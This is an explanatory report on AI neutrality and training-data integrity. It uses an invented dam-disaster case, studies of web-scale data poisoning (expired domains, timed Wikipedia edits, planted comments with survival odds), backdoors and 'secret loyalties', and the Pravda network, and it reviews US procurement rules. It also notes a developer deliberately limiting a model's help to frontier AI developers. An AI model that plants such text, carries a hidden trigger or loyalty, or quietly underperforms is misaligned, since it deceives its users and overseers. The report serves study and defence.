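# Whether AI systems that learn from outside data can be kept neutral and safe from manipulation

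## How AI systems learn from outside data and where they can be manipulated

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do many search assistants and coding tools. Developers gather a vast amount of text, mostly from the public web, and use an automatic procedure to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's predictions fit that text. These weights, rather than answers written by programmers, determine how the model responds to what a user types.

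Strangers wrote most of the text that AI systems learn from, and some of them may have wanted to influence the models trained on it. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued jointly with the FBI and allied agencies, argues that models get their decision logic from data, so whoever can alter the data can alter the logic. A model can also end up favouring one side of a dispute without any tampering, because the web already favoured that side.

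### One answer, three possible causes

In an invented case, a dam fails at Karsel, near the border between two hostile countries, and the flood kills several hundred people downstream. The upstream government, which owned the dam, blames saboteurs from across the border, while the downstream government blames years of neglected maintenance. No inquiry settles the matter. Three years later, a student asks a chatbot who was responsible, and it confidently answers that saboteurs were.

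The student cannot tell where that answer came from. The model may have inherited it from its training data, since the upstream country has the larger press and more web pages repeat its version. An outsider may have planted it by publishing or altering text to change what chatbots answer. Or the developer may have chosen it by trusting some sources over others, rewarding certain answers in training, or instructing the chatbot directly. The answer could be worded identically in all three cases, but the remedy differs. A developer can rebalance its data to correct an inherited bias, but it has to find and block planted text, and it has no reason to correct a bias it wanted.

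The boundaries are not always sharp. When a state newspaper prints the sabotage story for its own readers, without chatbots in mind, the story still reaches language models. A general tendency to favour one side is a slant, whatever its origin, and it appears without any special cue.

### From the web to the training set

The path starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves a copy of each page it reaches. Common Crawl, a small nonprofit founded in 2007, runs one of the best-known crawlers and gives away its archive, which many developers use to build training sets. Its September 2026 archive holds 2.17 billion pages, which is still only a sample of the web. The crawler gives priority to pages near the web's well-linked core. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it generally saves a random selection of a site's pages, and a site's owner can block it with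 two lines in a file named robots.txt. In the Karsel case, if the downstream country's newspapers block crawlers and the upstream country's do not, the record leans towards sabotage before any developer has looked at it.

Anyone who can post text on a public page can add to the data used at this stage, including people who comment on forums or upload code. Commercial developers also use sources beyond the open web. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, lists Common Crawl, the code-sharing site GitHub, the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, pages from the company's own crawler, licensed datasets, private datasets from other suppliers, physical texts, some users' conversations, employees' use of internal models, and text generated by other AI models. A different set of people could slip manipulative material into each of these sources.

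Developers then discard most of the raw web text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in unusual detail, as the Allen Institute for AI released the data and code behind every stage of its models. The team started with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents. They used rules to remove spam and adult sites, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, reduced this to 9.7 billion. Small classifiers sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and graded their quality, and the team favoured those with high grades, repeating the best up to seven times. The final mix held about 6 trillion tokens (the words and word pieces that models process), with 76.1 per cent from Common Crawl's web pages and 0.04 per cent from Wikipedia and its sister project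 Wikibooks.

All of these steps change what the model will learn about Karsel, though none is meant to have a political effect. The language filter removes both countries' local press except what they publish in English, which benefits a government with an English-language news service. The quality grader gives higher scores to text that resembles its own training examples, which the Olmo team took largely from question-and-answer and chat collections. A tidy explainer may therefore outrank an engineer's rambling account of cracks in the dam wall. Deduplication can help the weaker side by reducing four hundred copies of a wire story to something closer to one.

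Data poisoning is placing text in a training set to change how the trained model behaves. The poison rate is the share of the training data, usually counted in tokens, that the attacker supplied. Six million tokens of planted articles, about as much as fifty novels, would be one millionth of the Olmo mix. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) warn in *AI Integrity*, a threat analysis from the think tank IAPS, that even a few hundred documents can be enough for some attacks. Outsiders cannot know which pages will survive the filters, but an employee or an intruder on the developer's network can see which ones did, and can also alter the collection after filtering.

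A developer who suspects any of this needs provenance, a record of where data or a model came from and what people did to it. The NSA guidance recommends a signed log of every change, which people can add to but not erase from. With such a log, a developer could list the Karsel pages and see where each came from and whether anyone had changed it since. Outsiders can search for such pages in Olmo 3's training data because it is public, but they can't do this with most commercial systems. Graders at a research group in Dublin judged in AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's summary describes the training data mostly at a high level.

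### What training does with the text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The software feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The software then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and repeats this process across trillions of tokens. Pretraining and two shorter follow-up stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors for the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights.

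The average penalty over many passages is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose the words "The Karsel dam failed because of" are followed by "sabotage" in 70 per cent of their appearances in the training set and by "neglect" in the other 30 per cent. The best prediction is then 0.7 for "sabotage" and 0.3 for "neglect", whatever actually caused the failure. Real passages vary more than this, and a model also learns which kinds of writer tell which story. Still, pretraining rewards the model for matching the patterns in its training text, including any slant, and a planted article affects those patterns in the same way as an honest one.

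The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. The Olmo team then trained theirs further on 100 billion tokens of selected material, more than half of it synthetic, meaning other models had written or rewritten it. Much of this was mathematics and code, which was unlikely to mention Karsel. But where developers use synthetic text about history or politics, one model's bias can pass to the next without passing through a web page.

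Post-training uses smaller and more carefully chosen data to turn the base model into an assistant or agent. Developers give the model sample answers to imitate, then pairs of answers in which one is better, and then tasks to attempt. They then adjust its weights to make the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely. At this stage the developer decides what counts as a good reply to the student, which might be both accounts with the evidence for each, a verdict, or a polite refusal to judge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes post-training towards the values in a written "constitution" and mentions workers, recruited through outside platforms, who choose between answers.

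Employees, contractors and suppliers of examples can add data at this stage, and users can too, in a small way. Anthropic may train on conversations when users send feedback on them or otherwise give permission. Banerjee and Aarne point out that users who coordinated their ratings could gradually push a model towards the answers they liked without breaking into any system. Under the NSA guidance, user feedback should get the same protection as training data.

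An attacker may plant a backdoor instead of a general slant. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. The chatbot would then give the student a balanced account of Karsel and tell the sabotage story only when the trigger appears, such as signs that the user works in a foreign ministry. A secret loyalty goes further than a backdoor. It is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of one particular person or organisation, in its strongest form whenever there is a chance to do so. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the gravest long-term danger, although they judged in 2026 that models could not yet scheme on somebody's behalf.

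### Between the finished model and the answer

A trained model's weights are files stored and run on servers. An intruder or employee who can reach those servers might replace the weights with a doctored set, which would bypass every precaution taken with the data. In a separate essay, Banerjee recommends signed records of how a model was made and regular checks of the running files against a reference. Model signing attaches a cryptographic signature to model files so that later changes can be detected.

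The company that offers the chatbot, called its operator, then writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precede every conversation. The operator may be the developer or one of its customers. In August 2026 the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted a passage from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5 about Anthropic's suspension of access to two models. Anthropic had suspended access in June to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July. Both events happened after the model's training data ended, so the passage was its only source on them. In it, Anthropic instructs the model to confirm the suspension, give a fair account without personal opinions, and point to Anthropic's own statement. The developer chose mild instructions here, but an operator with a stake in Karsel could as easily write that saboteurs destroyed the dam, without changing any of the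 model's weights.

Developers also put software around the model, such as safeguards that block certain requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. Users may not notice such choices. In June 2026, Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, highlighted Anthropic's disclosure, in the launch documentation for the earlier Claude Fable 5, that it had limited the model's effectiveness for people developing frontier language models.

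Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they fetch documents while answering, often from web search, and their weights don't change. Retrieval allows a chatbot to cite an inquiry that reported last week. It also allows anyone whose page ranks well in the search to influence the answer without waiting for a training run. The risk is greatest in a data void, a topic with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones dominate the results. For example, a search for the dam's last safety inspection may find only three pages, all of them bad, even if there are thousands of good pages about the disaster at Karsel. Publishing text in bulk so that language models will absorb or cite it, through training or search, is called LLM grooming.

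A hostile web page can give a model instructions as well as false information. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terminology from the US standards institute NIST, traces many weaknesses of these systems to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel. A page about the dam can therefore contain a sentence that the model treats as an order.

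The student's wording is also an input to the system. Asking "Why did saboteurs destroy the Karsel dam?" can produce a different answer from asking "What caused the Karsel dam to fail?" The wording affects only that conversation unless the developer later trains on it. Fable 5.1 was released on 1 September 2026 with a knowledge cutoff in June, and later versions learn from newer web data. If the student posts the chatbot's paragraph on a forum, a crawler may collect it, adding one more source for the sabotage story.

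### Why a learned tilt is hard to find

If a programmer had written the chatbot by hand, the sabotage answer would be in a line of code. A reviewer could search for "Karsel", find the line, look up who added it and delete it. A model contains no such line. The passages about the dam changed a great many weights by tiny amounts, and the same weights help produce answers about football and tax law. Banerjee and Aarne write that security tools can flag a change to ordinary code, while poisoned examples become part of a model's learned behaviour and leave no obvious trace.

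Developers also struggle to trace a bias to particular examples among trillions of tokens, or to remove it without harming the model's general ability. Further training can suppress the open bias, but Banerjee and Aarne judge that subtler patterns often persist.

Some tampering can be detected. If a saboteur adds random noise to the weights, the model's predictions abruptly get worse, and developers can see this by comparing it with copies they saved earlier in training. Anyone can also look for a slant with a black-box audit, a test that uses only a model's inputs and outputs. The tester asks many questions in many wordings and counts the answers. This will reveal a tendency that appears everywhere, but it may miss a backdoor, because the tester would have to stumble on the trigger. The count also doesn't show what caused a slant. If the chatbot blames saboteurs in eighty replies out of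 a hundred, the cause could be the web, an attacker or the developer.

### Neutrality and integrity

Two questions therefore need separate answers. Does the system take sides? And has anyone changed it who had no right to?

People disagree about what neutrality would require, and testers often measure something narrower, even-handedness, which means helping equally well with opposing political requests. Integrity is a separate concern. It is the security property that nobody has altered the data, weights or software without authorisation.

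A chatbot can have integrity without being neutral. Even if the developer's records are complete, every signature checks out, and nobody has planted text about Karsel, the chatbot may still blame saboteurs, because most people writing about it in English online did or because the developer wanted it to. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as an attack that makes a system work against its intended objectives and towards the attacker's. A developer who deliberately biases the chatbot does not commit an integrity violation under this definition, however unfair the answer is to the downstream country.

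A chatbot can also give neutral answers after its security has been compromised. An intruder might rewrite the system prompt of a slanted chatbot so that it presents both governments' accounts fairly. Its answers would improve, but it would have lost its integrity, because another intruder could change the prompt the same way. A chatbot with a backdoor might also treat both sides alike through ten thousand test questions, then favor one side when someone supplies the cue that triggers the backdoor.

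## What it would mean for an AI system to be neutral

Suppose the developer of the Karsel chatbot has clean data and secure servers, and wants an answer that takes no side. The developer still has to decide what that answer would look like. It could give the two governments' accounts equal space, weigh them by the evidence, or decline to discuss the disaster. Some readers would call any of these partisan.

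*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines neutrality as impartiality, or not favouring some political viewpoints over others. It draws on political philosophy and on how developers build models to argue that no system can be fully neutral, then proposes eight ways to get closer to neutrality.

### The argument for impossibility

Fisher and colleagues hold that neutrality is subjective, because an answer that looks neutral from one political or cultural standpoint looks biased from another. People in the two countries would judge the Karsel answer differently because they apply different standards, but a chatbot might still meet one of those standards. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, 2026) uses such disagreement to define a standard, under which an answer is neutral if it wins as much approval as possible from groups with opposing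 views, and similar approval from each. The study tested chatbots against this definition using 208,152 ratings from 7,434 people.

Another premise is that the political spectrum has no neutral point, since moderate views are political positions too. A chatbot that always recommended the compromise on gun control would be campaigning for that compromise. This is a good objection to defining neutrality as taking the middle position, but a much weaker one to defining it as even-handedness, because a chatbot can write equally good speeches for gun owners and gun-control campaigners without taking a position itself.

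Silence isn't neutral either, because it favours the stronger side. If the chatbot refuses to discuss Karsel, the student is left with whichever version more newspapers print. Neutrality of effect therefore seems impossible, since any answer or refusal will help somebody. A developer could still apply the same rules to both sides.

Fisher and colleagues also point out that neutrality itself depends on values, such as tolerance and civility, that some people reject. They concede that people who accept those values may be able to achieve some forms of neutrality. One is neutrality of justification, which means defending political principles without claiming that one way of life is better than others.

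Their last theoretical premise is that nobody can verify neutrality, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. Even if that is right, a system might be neutral without anyone being able to prove it. Testers can also give a chatbot matched requests from opposing sides and compare its answers, without knowing its effects or its developer's motives.

The practical premises are easier to accept. Training data and the people who rate answers carry biases, some of them unintended. Models also choose their words partly at random, so one that is balanced on average can still tilt in a particular answer. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief by members of the same team, adds that nobody can build a model without biased human input. These problems limit how close a developer can get to neutrality, though the paper describes the technical obstacle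 as current.

The premises show that no system can be neutral in every sense at once, and that choosing a sense is a political decision. They don't rule out a system that comes close to one stated definition, so the paper's title overstates its argument. The paper partly concedes this by adopting the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality can be a matter of degree.

### Eight approximations

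The eight techniques each involve a trade-off. They work at three levels: a single answer, one system's behaviour across all its users, and all the systems in use.

| Level | Technique | Example | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The chatbot declines a political request | It can withhold facts people need, such as a minority's legal rights |
| One answer | Avoidance | Asked what share of the budget schools should get, it gives the ages of schoolchildren | The user learns little, and a more relevant fact, such as the current share, can look like an endorsement |
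| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | It sets out the arguments for and against gun control | Somebody must decide which views are reasonable, and the answers get long |
| One answer | Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as biased | The answer can still persuade people |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | It is equally informative about voter registration in Texas and in California | It can give everyone the same slanted answer |
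| One system | Reflective neutrality | It gives liberals liberal answers and conservatives conservative ones | Users hear their own opinions back |
| One system | System transparency | The developer publishes a "political nutrition label" listing the model's leanings | Users who know about a bias can still be swayed by it |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Chatbots with different leanings compete for users | Users must know each chatbot's leaning, and contradictory answers may confuse them |

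A developer can't adopt all eight of the techniques for neutrality that Fisher and colleagues describe, because some conflict. They write uniform neutrality as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), meaning that system M should answer question x in about the same way whether the information it has about the user is K or L. Reflective neutrality requires the answers to differ. A technique can also make a single answer neutral but fail across many. Declining to joke about a politician is neutral by itself, but a chatbot that declines only when the politician belongs to one party favors that party.

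Diversity is the hardest to secure, because no single developer controls it. The paper's formal test requires answers to vary across systems by more than some threshold. Nine chatbots leaning mildly left and one leaning hard right could pass that test, though few people would call the market balanced. A chatbot's branding can also mislead users about its politics. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots from 2025, including two that conservative social media companies had built as alternatives to mainstream ones. Gab's Arya rated Democrats 20 out of 100 and Republicans 70, presumably as its makers intended. Truth Social's Truth Search came out left of centre, even though it cited a handful of conservative outlets.

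### When the evidence favours one side

Whether human activity causes climate change is a factual question, but people's answers divide along political lines. The evidence overwhelmingly supports yes, so a chatbot cannot be accurate and also give the two positions equal weight. If it gave equal space to the case for no, a reader could reasonably conclude that climate scientists were evenly split, which is false. But if it just answers yes, it sides with one political camp against part of another.

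Fisher and colleagues say their own procedure for choosing a technique handles this question poorly. They also warn that the quality of information may differ between political camps, so a developer who balances the viewpoints may let in misinformation. Stray's measure has a similar weakness. If one group dislikes the accurate answer, a chatbot might get more balanced approval by being vague.

Wikipedia's editors partly address this problem by giving views space in proportion to their standing. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a comparison of Wikipedia with the AI-written encyclopedia Grokipedia, adapts their rule into a definition. A neutral article presents significant views proportionally, doesn't exaggerate fringe ones, and doesn't state seriously contested claims as facts. On the cause of climate change, this gives the accurate answer if "seriously contested" means contested among scientists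 rather than among voters, and somebody has to choose between those meanings before applying the rule.

Separating facts from policy also helps. Whether to tax carbon depends partly on what people value, so a chatbot can present several positions without misstating anything. Where the evidence is inconclusive, as at Karsel, an accurate answer is also a balanced one, because it has to include both accounts.

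Developers can also make the opposite mistake of treating settled questions as open. Fisher and colleagues turned articles of the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into opinion questions that they thought a chatbot should answer directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, offered several viewpoints in 68.8 per cent of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7 per cent. Whether that is a failure depends on which questions one considers open to reasonable disagreement, and none of the techniques in the table can determine that.

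### The US government's definition

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs US agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order has no rule for cases where the two principles conflict.

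Under the neutrality principle, developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A model may therefore write a speech against gun control when a user asks for one. A developer could probably also have its chatbot argue from a conservative standpoint if it openly told users so, but it could not do this through a hidden instruction. In practice, this part of the order is closer to the transparency techniques in the table than to a requirement of balance.

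The word "intentionally" also excludes much of the bias a chatbot can learn from its data. If the Karsel chatbot picked up the sabotage story from training data that included state media, nobody encoded that judgment on purpose. Its answer might still violate the truth-seeking principle, because it didn't acknowledge that the evidence is contradictory. That principle is less likely to cover bias on questions of value, such as a habit of giving one side's arguments first and in more detail. To remove that habit, a developer has to decide deliberately what balance looks like, and an unfriendly official could call that decision an encoded judgment.

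The White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order in memorandum M-26-04, which its director signed on 11 December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Vendors must supply

- an acceptable use policy,
- a model, system or data card, which summarises such things as training, risks and test scores,
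- guidance for users, and
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

Agencies may ask for more, including system prompts, content filters, the methods and results of bias tests, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government's regulations. But a vendor can meet the minimum without showing an agency its system prompt or any bias tests. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights where they can. The memorandum exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

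The administration justifies the order with examples of developers' choices overriding accuracy. According to the order, one image generator changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers because its developer had trained it to put DEI first. The order does not regulate the private market, and it asks agencies to give vendors latitude. Its focus on intention is also practical, because a developer can control what it deliberately builds in but can't promise a model free of every bias. Brookings, which criticizes the order, agrees that chatbots have historically leaned liberal, "and sometimes deliberately so".

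Critics of the order object that it takes a side while demanding neutrality. The only dogma it names is DEI, which it defines to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers study both empirically, so a model that follows the order's truth-seeking principle may have to report their findings. Brookings considers pressure to make chatbots more conservative "under the guise of neutrality" a threat to public trust in itself, although in its tests, only Grok had moved noticeably to the right.

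### How agencies have applied it

M-26-04 gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the resulting rules differ. In May the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) introduced a contract clause that says a contractor's system may not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. This covers inherited bias as well as deliberate bias. Contractors must test for bias, using pairs of matched prompts where feasible, and fix at their own expense any material bias that the government identifies. The department can withhold payment if they don't. For now the clause doesn't apply to the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's laboratories.

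This closes the gap left by the word "intentionally", but it worsens the conflict with accuracy. Read literally, the clause forbids a chatbot from disfavouring the view that humans are not warming the planet, yet it also requires factual, grounded answers. A contracting officer would have to decide which requirement takes precedence.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing contracts for other agencies, took the opposite approach after two rounds of public comment. Its March draft kept DEI as the example of a forbidden dogma. The law firm Baker Botts warned that the draft gave no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure, so a company's routine tests for demographic bias might count as ideological. The June draft dropped the DEI example but, according to another law firm, Venable (2026), listed training data selection, fine-tuning,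 retrieval sources and system prompts as ways a contractor might embed a forbidden judgment. These are also most of the tools a developer would use to correct a slant.

In August, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other civil society organisations asked GSA to remove the principles. The groups called the principles technically infeasible and poorly defined, and argued that an administration could use its own benchmarks to push developers towards its politics. The software industry group BSA asked for widely available tests instead of undisclosed government ones.

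GSA dropped much of the language. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the final clause, in force since 19 October, no longer bans embedded partisan judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users ask for facts or analysis. They must also tell the government within seven days about any material change that materially increases bias, a requirement that does not mention intent. GSA kept the right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend a model at any time.

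Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, said the changes showed how unworkable the original requirement was, both technically and contractually (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agreed that the government should test models for bias. But she worried that "unsolicited ideological content" could mean very different things to different people, and that officials might use the phrase to exclude vendors whose content they disliked.

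## How planted text reaches a training set

Even if a developer defines neutrality carefully, outsiders can make a model less neutral by planting text in its training data. After they publish the text on a web page, a crawler has to save the page, and the text then has to pass filters that discard most of what crawlers collect.

In most early research on data poisoning, researchers added the poisoned examples to a training set themselves and measured the effect on the model. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could get such examples in. Both relied on knowing in advance which pages a dataset would use.

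### Expired domains and timed edits

Some datasets are lists of web addresses. LAION-400M pairs the addresses of about 400 million images with captions, and anyone training on it has to download the images from the original sites. If a site's owner has let the domain name lapse, a stranger can buy it and serve different images from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or of a similar dataset, COYO-700M, for $60 a year. Earlier poisoning experiments had succeeded with shares that small.

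The team bought a few lapsed domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for images that had changed after their domains changed owners, and found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack.

After the team's warning, the maintainers of six datasets added cryptographic hashes, fingerprints that let a downloader reject any file that has changed. But harmless changes, such as resizing an image, also change the hash, so these files get rejected too. In one older dataset, 2.9 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of them matched the originals.

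Common Crawl and Wikipedia publish stored copies of pages, so an attacker has to change a page shortly before it is copied. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is live when the page is copied stays in that snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated from public edit records that well-timed edits could have got into 6.5 per cent of the articles in an English Wikipedia snapshot. The median across the other languages they studied was 8.2 per cent. They doubted that anyone would reach these figures in practice, since Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusers. They also suggested holding each snapshot back for a day, by which time editors have undone about 90 per cent of the vandalism they eventually revert, compared with 50 per cent after five minutes.

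Wikipedia is also a tiny part of a modern training set. To reach the rest, an attacker needs a way to add text to many websites they don't own.

### The odds for a planted comment

Comment sections are one such way. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment aimed at a random web page would end up in a training set. Suppose somebody wants models to learn that saboteurs destroyed the Karsel dam, and tries to post that claim under articles across the web. The chance that any one attempt succeeds is

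P(included) = P(page accepts the comment) × P(comment is captured) × P(page survives filtering)

where the second and third probabilities apply only to pages that passed the step before.

For the first factor, the team scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. In their own copies of the pages, they replaced the real comments with short planted questions and answers, then ran these copies through the tools that the Olmo developers had released. The first tool, which extracts a page's main text and drops menus and other clutter, kept 71.9 per cent of the comments. The filters then kept 5.5 per cent of the remaining pages.

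The whole chain gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent. Graf and colleagues took 250 surviving documents as the attacker's target, because earlier experiments had planted a backdoor with that many. At 0.13 per cent, the attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages:

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 190,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,460 |
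| The extracted text includes the comment | 71.9% | 4,640 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition, symbols and so on | 28.8% | 1,340 |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 540 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

Most of the pages lost after the first step were removed for reasons that had little to do with the planted text. Pages with their original comments survived the filters 7.2 per cent of the time, compared with 5.5 per cent for pages with planted text, a difference the team did not consider significant. The filters grade a page as a whole, so a false sentence is more likely to pass if it appears under a well-written article. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could strip out comments or filter them separately.

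Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. The team tested this with a small OpenAI model. Claims that one company was better than another survived the rewriting in 65.3 per cent of documents, while strings of random characters survived in 1.2 per cent. Rewriting may protect against some crude backdoors, but it would probably leave the Karsel claim in place.

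### Why advertisements fail

Graf and colleagues found that attackers can't plant text by buying the automated adverts that fill most web pages, even though anyone can pay to place these on thousands of websites. When a crawler fetches such a page, it gets an empty slot and a piece of JavaScript, code that fetches the advert only once the page loads in a reader's browser. The team found no text adverts among more than a million advert slots in Common Crawl.

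Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript. In tests reported by the web-hosting company Vercel in *The rise of the AI crawler*, OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's crawlers didn't either, but Google's and Apple's did. Because some crawlers do run JavaScript, Graf and colleagues also loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most of the adverts now appeared, but about three quarters of the slots opened in separate frames, whose contents the browser keeps out of the page's own text. A few slots did put text on the page, but none of it came from an advertiser. The team did not test sponsored articles or other adverts that a site's owner places by hand.

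### What the estimate leaves out

The figure of 3.4 per cent counts all pages with comments, including those where a stranger can't post. In a separate count by the same team, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems let people post without an account. If the same proportion held in the main sample and the attacker used only those pages, the number of attempts would rise from 190,000 to about 820,000. Spam filters and moderators would raise it further. To avoid harming anyone, Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own test sites, so they couldn't measure how many a real site would block or delete. They think automated posting could reach up to a million pages.

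The sampled pages were also already in Common Crawl. A real attacker has to post the text first and hope that the crawler, which collects only a sample of the web, later saves the page.

Graf and colleagues conclude that comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia supplies, since their figure of 0.13 per cent is higher than Wikipedia's 0.067 per cent share of the documents collected for Olmo 3. But this assumes that the attacker tries every page in the crawl, which would take billions of attempts. The calculation for 250 documents is more realistic.

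No one outside the large AI companies knows how closely Common Crawl resembles their private training sets. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon have all trained on it, according to an investigation by The Atlantic summarised in PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. But they filter it in their own ways, and some add pages from their own crawlers, so planted text may be more or less likely to reach their training sets than Olmo's.

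### Planted text found in real collections

Some opponents of AI run websites that serve crawlers endless mazes of machine-generated nonsense, mainly to waste the crawlers' time. A service called Poison Fountain instead supplies fluent text and computer code with deliberate errors, intended to damage the models that learn from it.

For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected eight web addresses that Reddit users had identified as sources of such material and looked for them in Common Crawl. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl captured 564 distinct documents from three of them. The team then searched FineWeb, a public training set built from earlier Common Crawl archives. The two archives they checked held 36 pages from one of the mazes, and one of those pages was in FineWeb. When the researchers ran archived pages from that maze through FineWeb's published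 filters, 3 per cent passed, a rate that predicts about one page out of 36. One page is weak evidence, but it suggests that running the filters offline, as Graf and colleagues did, can reasonably approximate what happens to real pages.

How often planted text survives also depends heavily on which filters are applied. Poison Fountain's prose survived 0.1 per cent of the time under one open pipeline, 13 per cent under a second and 50.8 per cent under a third. Graf and colleagues' last factor could vary as widely between developers.

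None of these pipelines checks whether a document is true. Zhang and colleagues read a sample of Poison Fountain's code documents by hand and found a fabricated fact, a misused function or broken logic in two thirds of them. Yet 93.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's code passed a standard filter for training code, compared with 95 per cent of ordinary code from GitHub. Somebody would first have to upload the code to a public repository for it to enter a training set this way. The team did not train a model on this material, so they could not say whether it does harm.

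### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

State propagandists publish on a much larger scale. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish posts from Russian state media and Telegram channels in bulk. By 28 October 2026 it had published 15 million articles in 47 languages, including 2.4 million on its English-language site, according to *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026), a report from the Finnish research company CheckFirst. Researchers disagree about whether the network is a case of LLM grooming.

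The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) considers it almost certain that the network is meant to shape language models' answers. Its April 2026 audit of Common Crawl, *Pravda in the pipeline*, found that the archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The number grew partly because the site leaves its pages open to crawlers and makes them easy to find. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites research showing that crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl respect a site's request to stay out. As in the Karsel example, when newspapers block crawlers, the other side's pages make up a larger share of the archive.

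Even so, 40,000 pages would make up only about one in 50,000 pages of a single monthly crawl. DFRLab argues that this is still "almost certainly" enough to skew answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, especially in languages with less text online. That is plausible for an obscure subject on which Pravda supplies much of the coverage. But the audit did not measure Pravda's share of the pages on any subject, so "almost certainly" is too strong.

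Pravda's material can also reach a training set through more trusted sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Of these links, 922 were in Russian, 580 in Ukrainian and only 133 in English. If a Wikipedia editor repeats a linked article's claims, and doesn't just link to it, those claims can enter a training set even when a filter blocks Pravda's own sites.

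Other Russian operators have planned to build their own reference works. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, UK and EU sanctions. The files include plans for Wikipedia-style sites, media outlets and fake think tanks meant to influence chatbots as well as people. The plans are good evidence of intent, but they don't show that any model learned from the sites.

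### The difference between being crawled and being learned

A page in Common Crawl may never reach a model, because the developer may not use that month's archive or may filter the page out. Even if the page is in the training set, the model may retain little of it. DFRLab tested what one model had retained by giving it an article's opening sentence and checking whether it could continue word for word. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, an older Meta model with a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, because post-training can hide what a model has memorised and developers rarely release base models that large.

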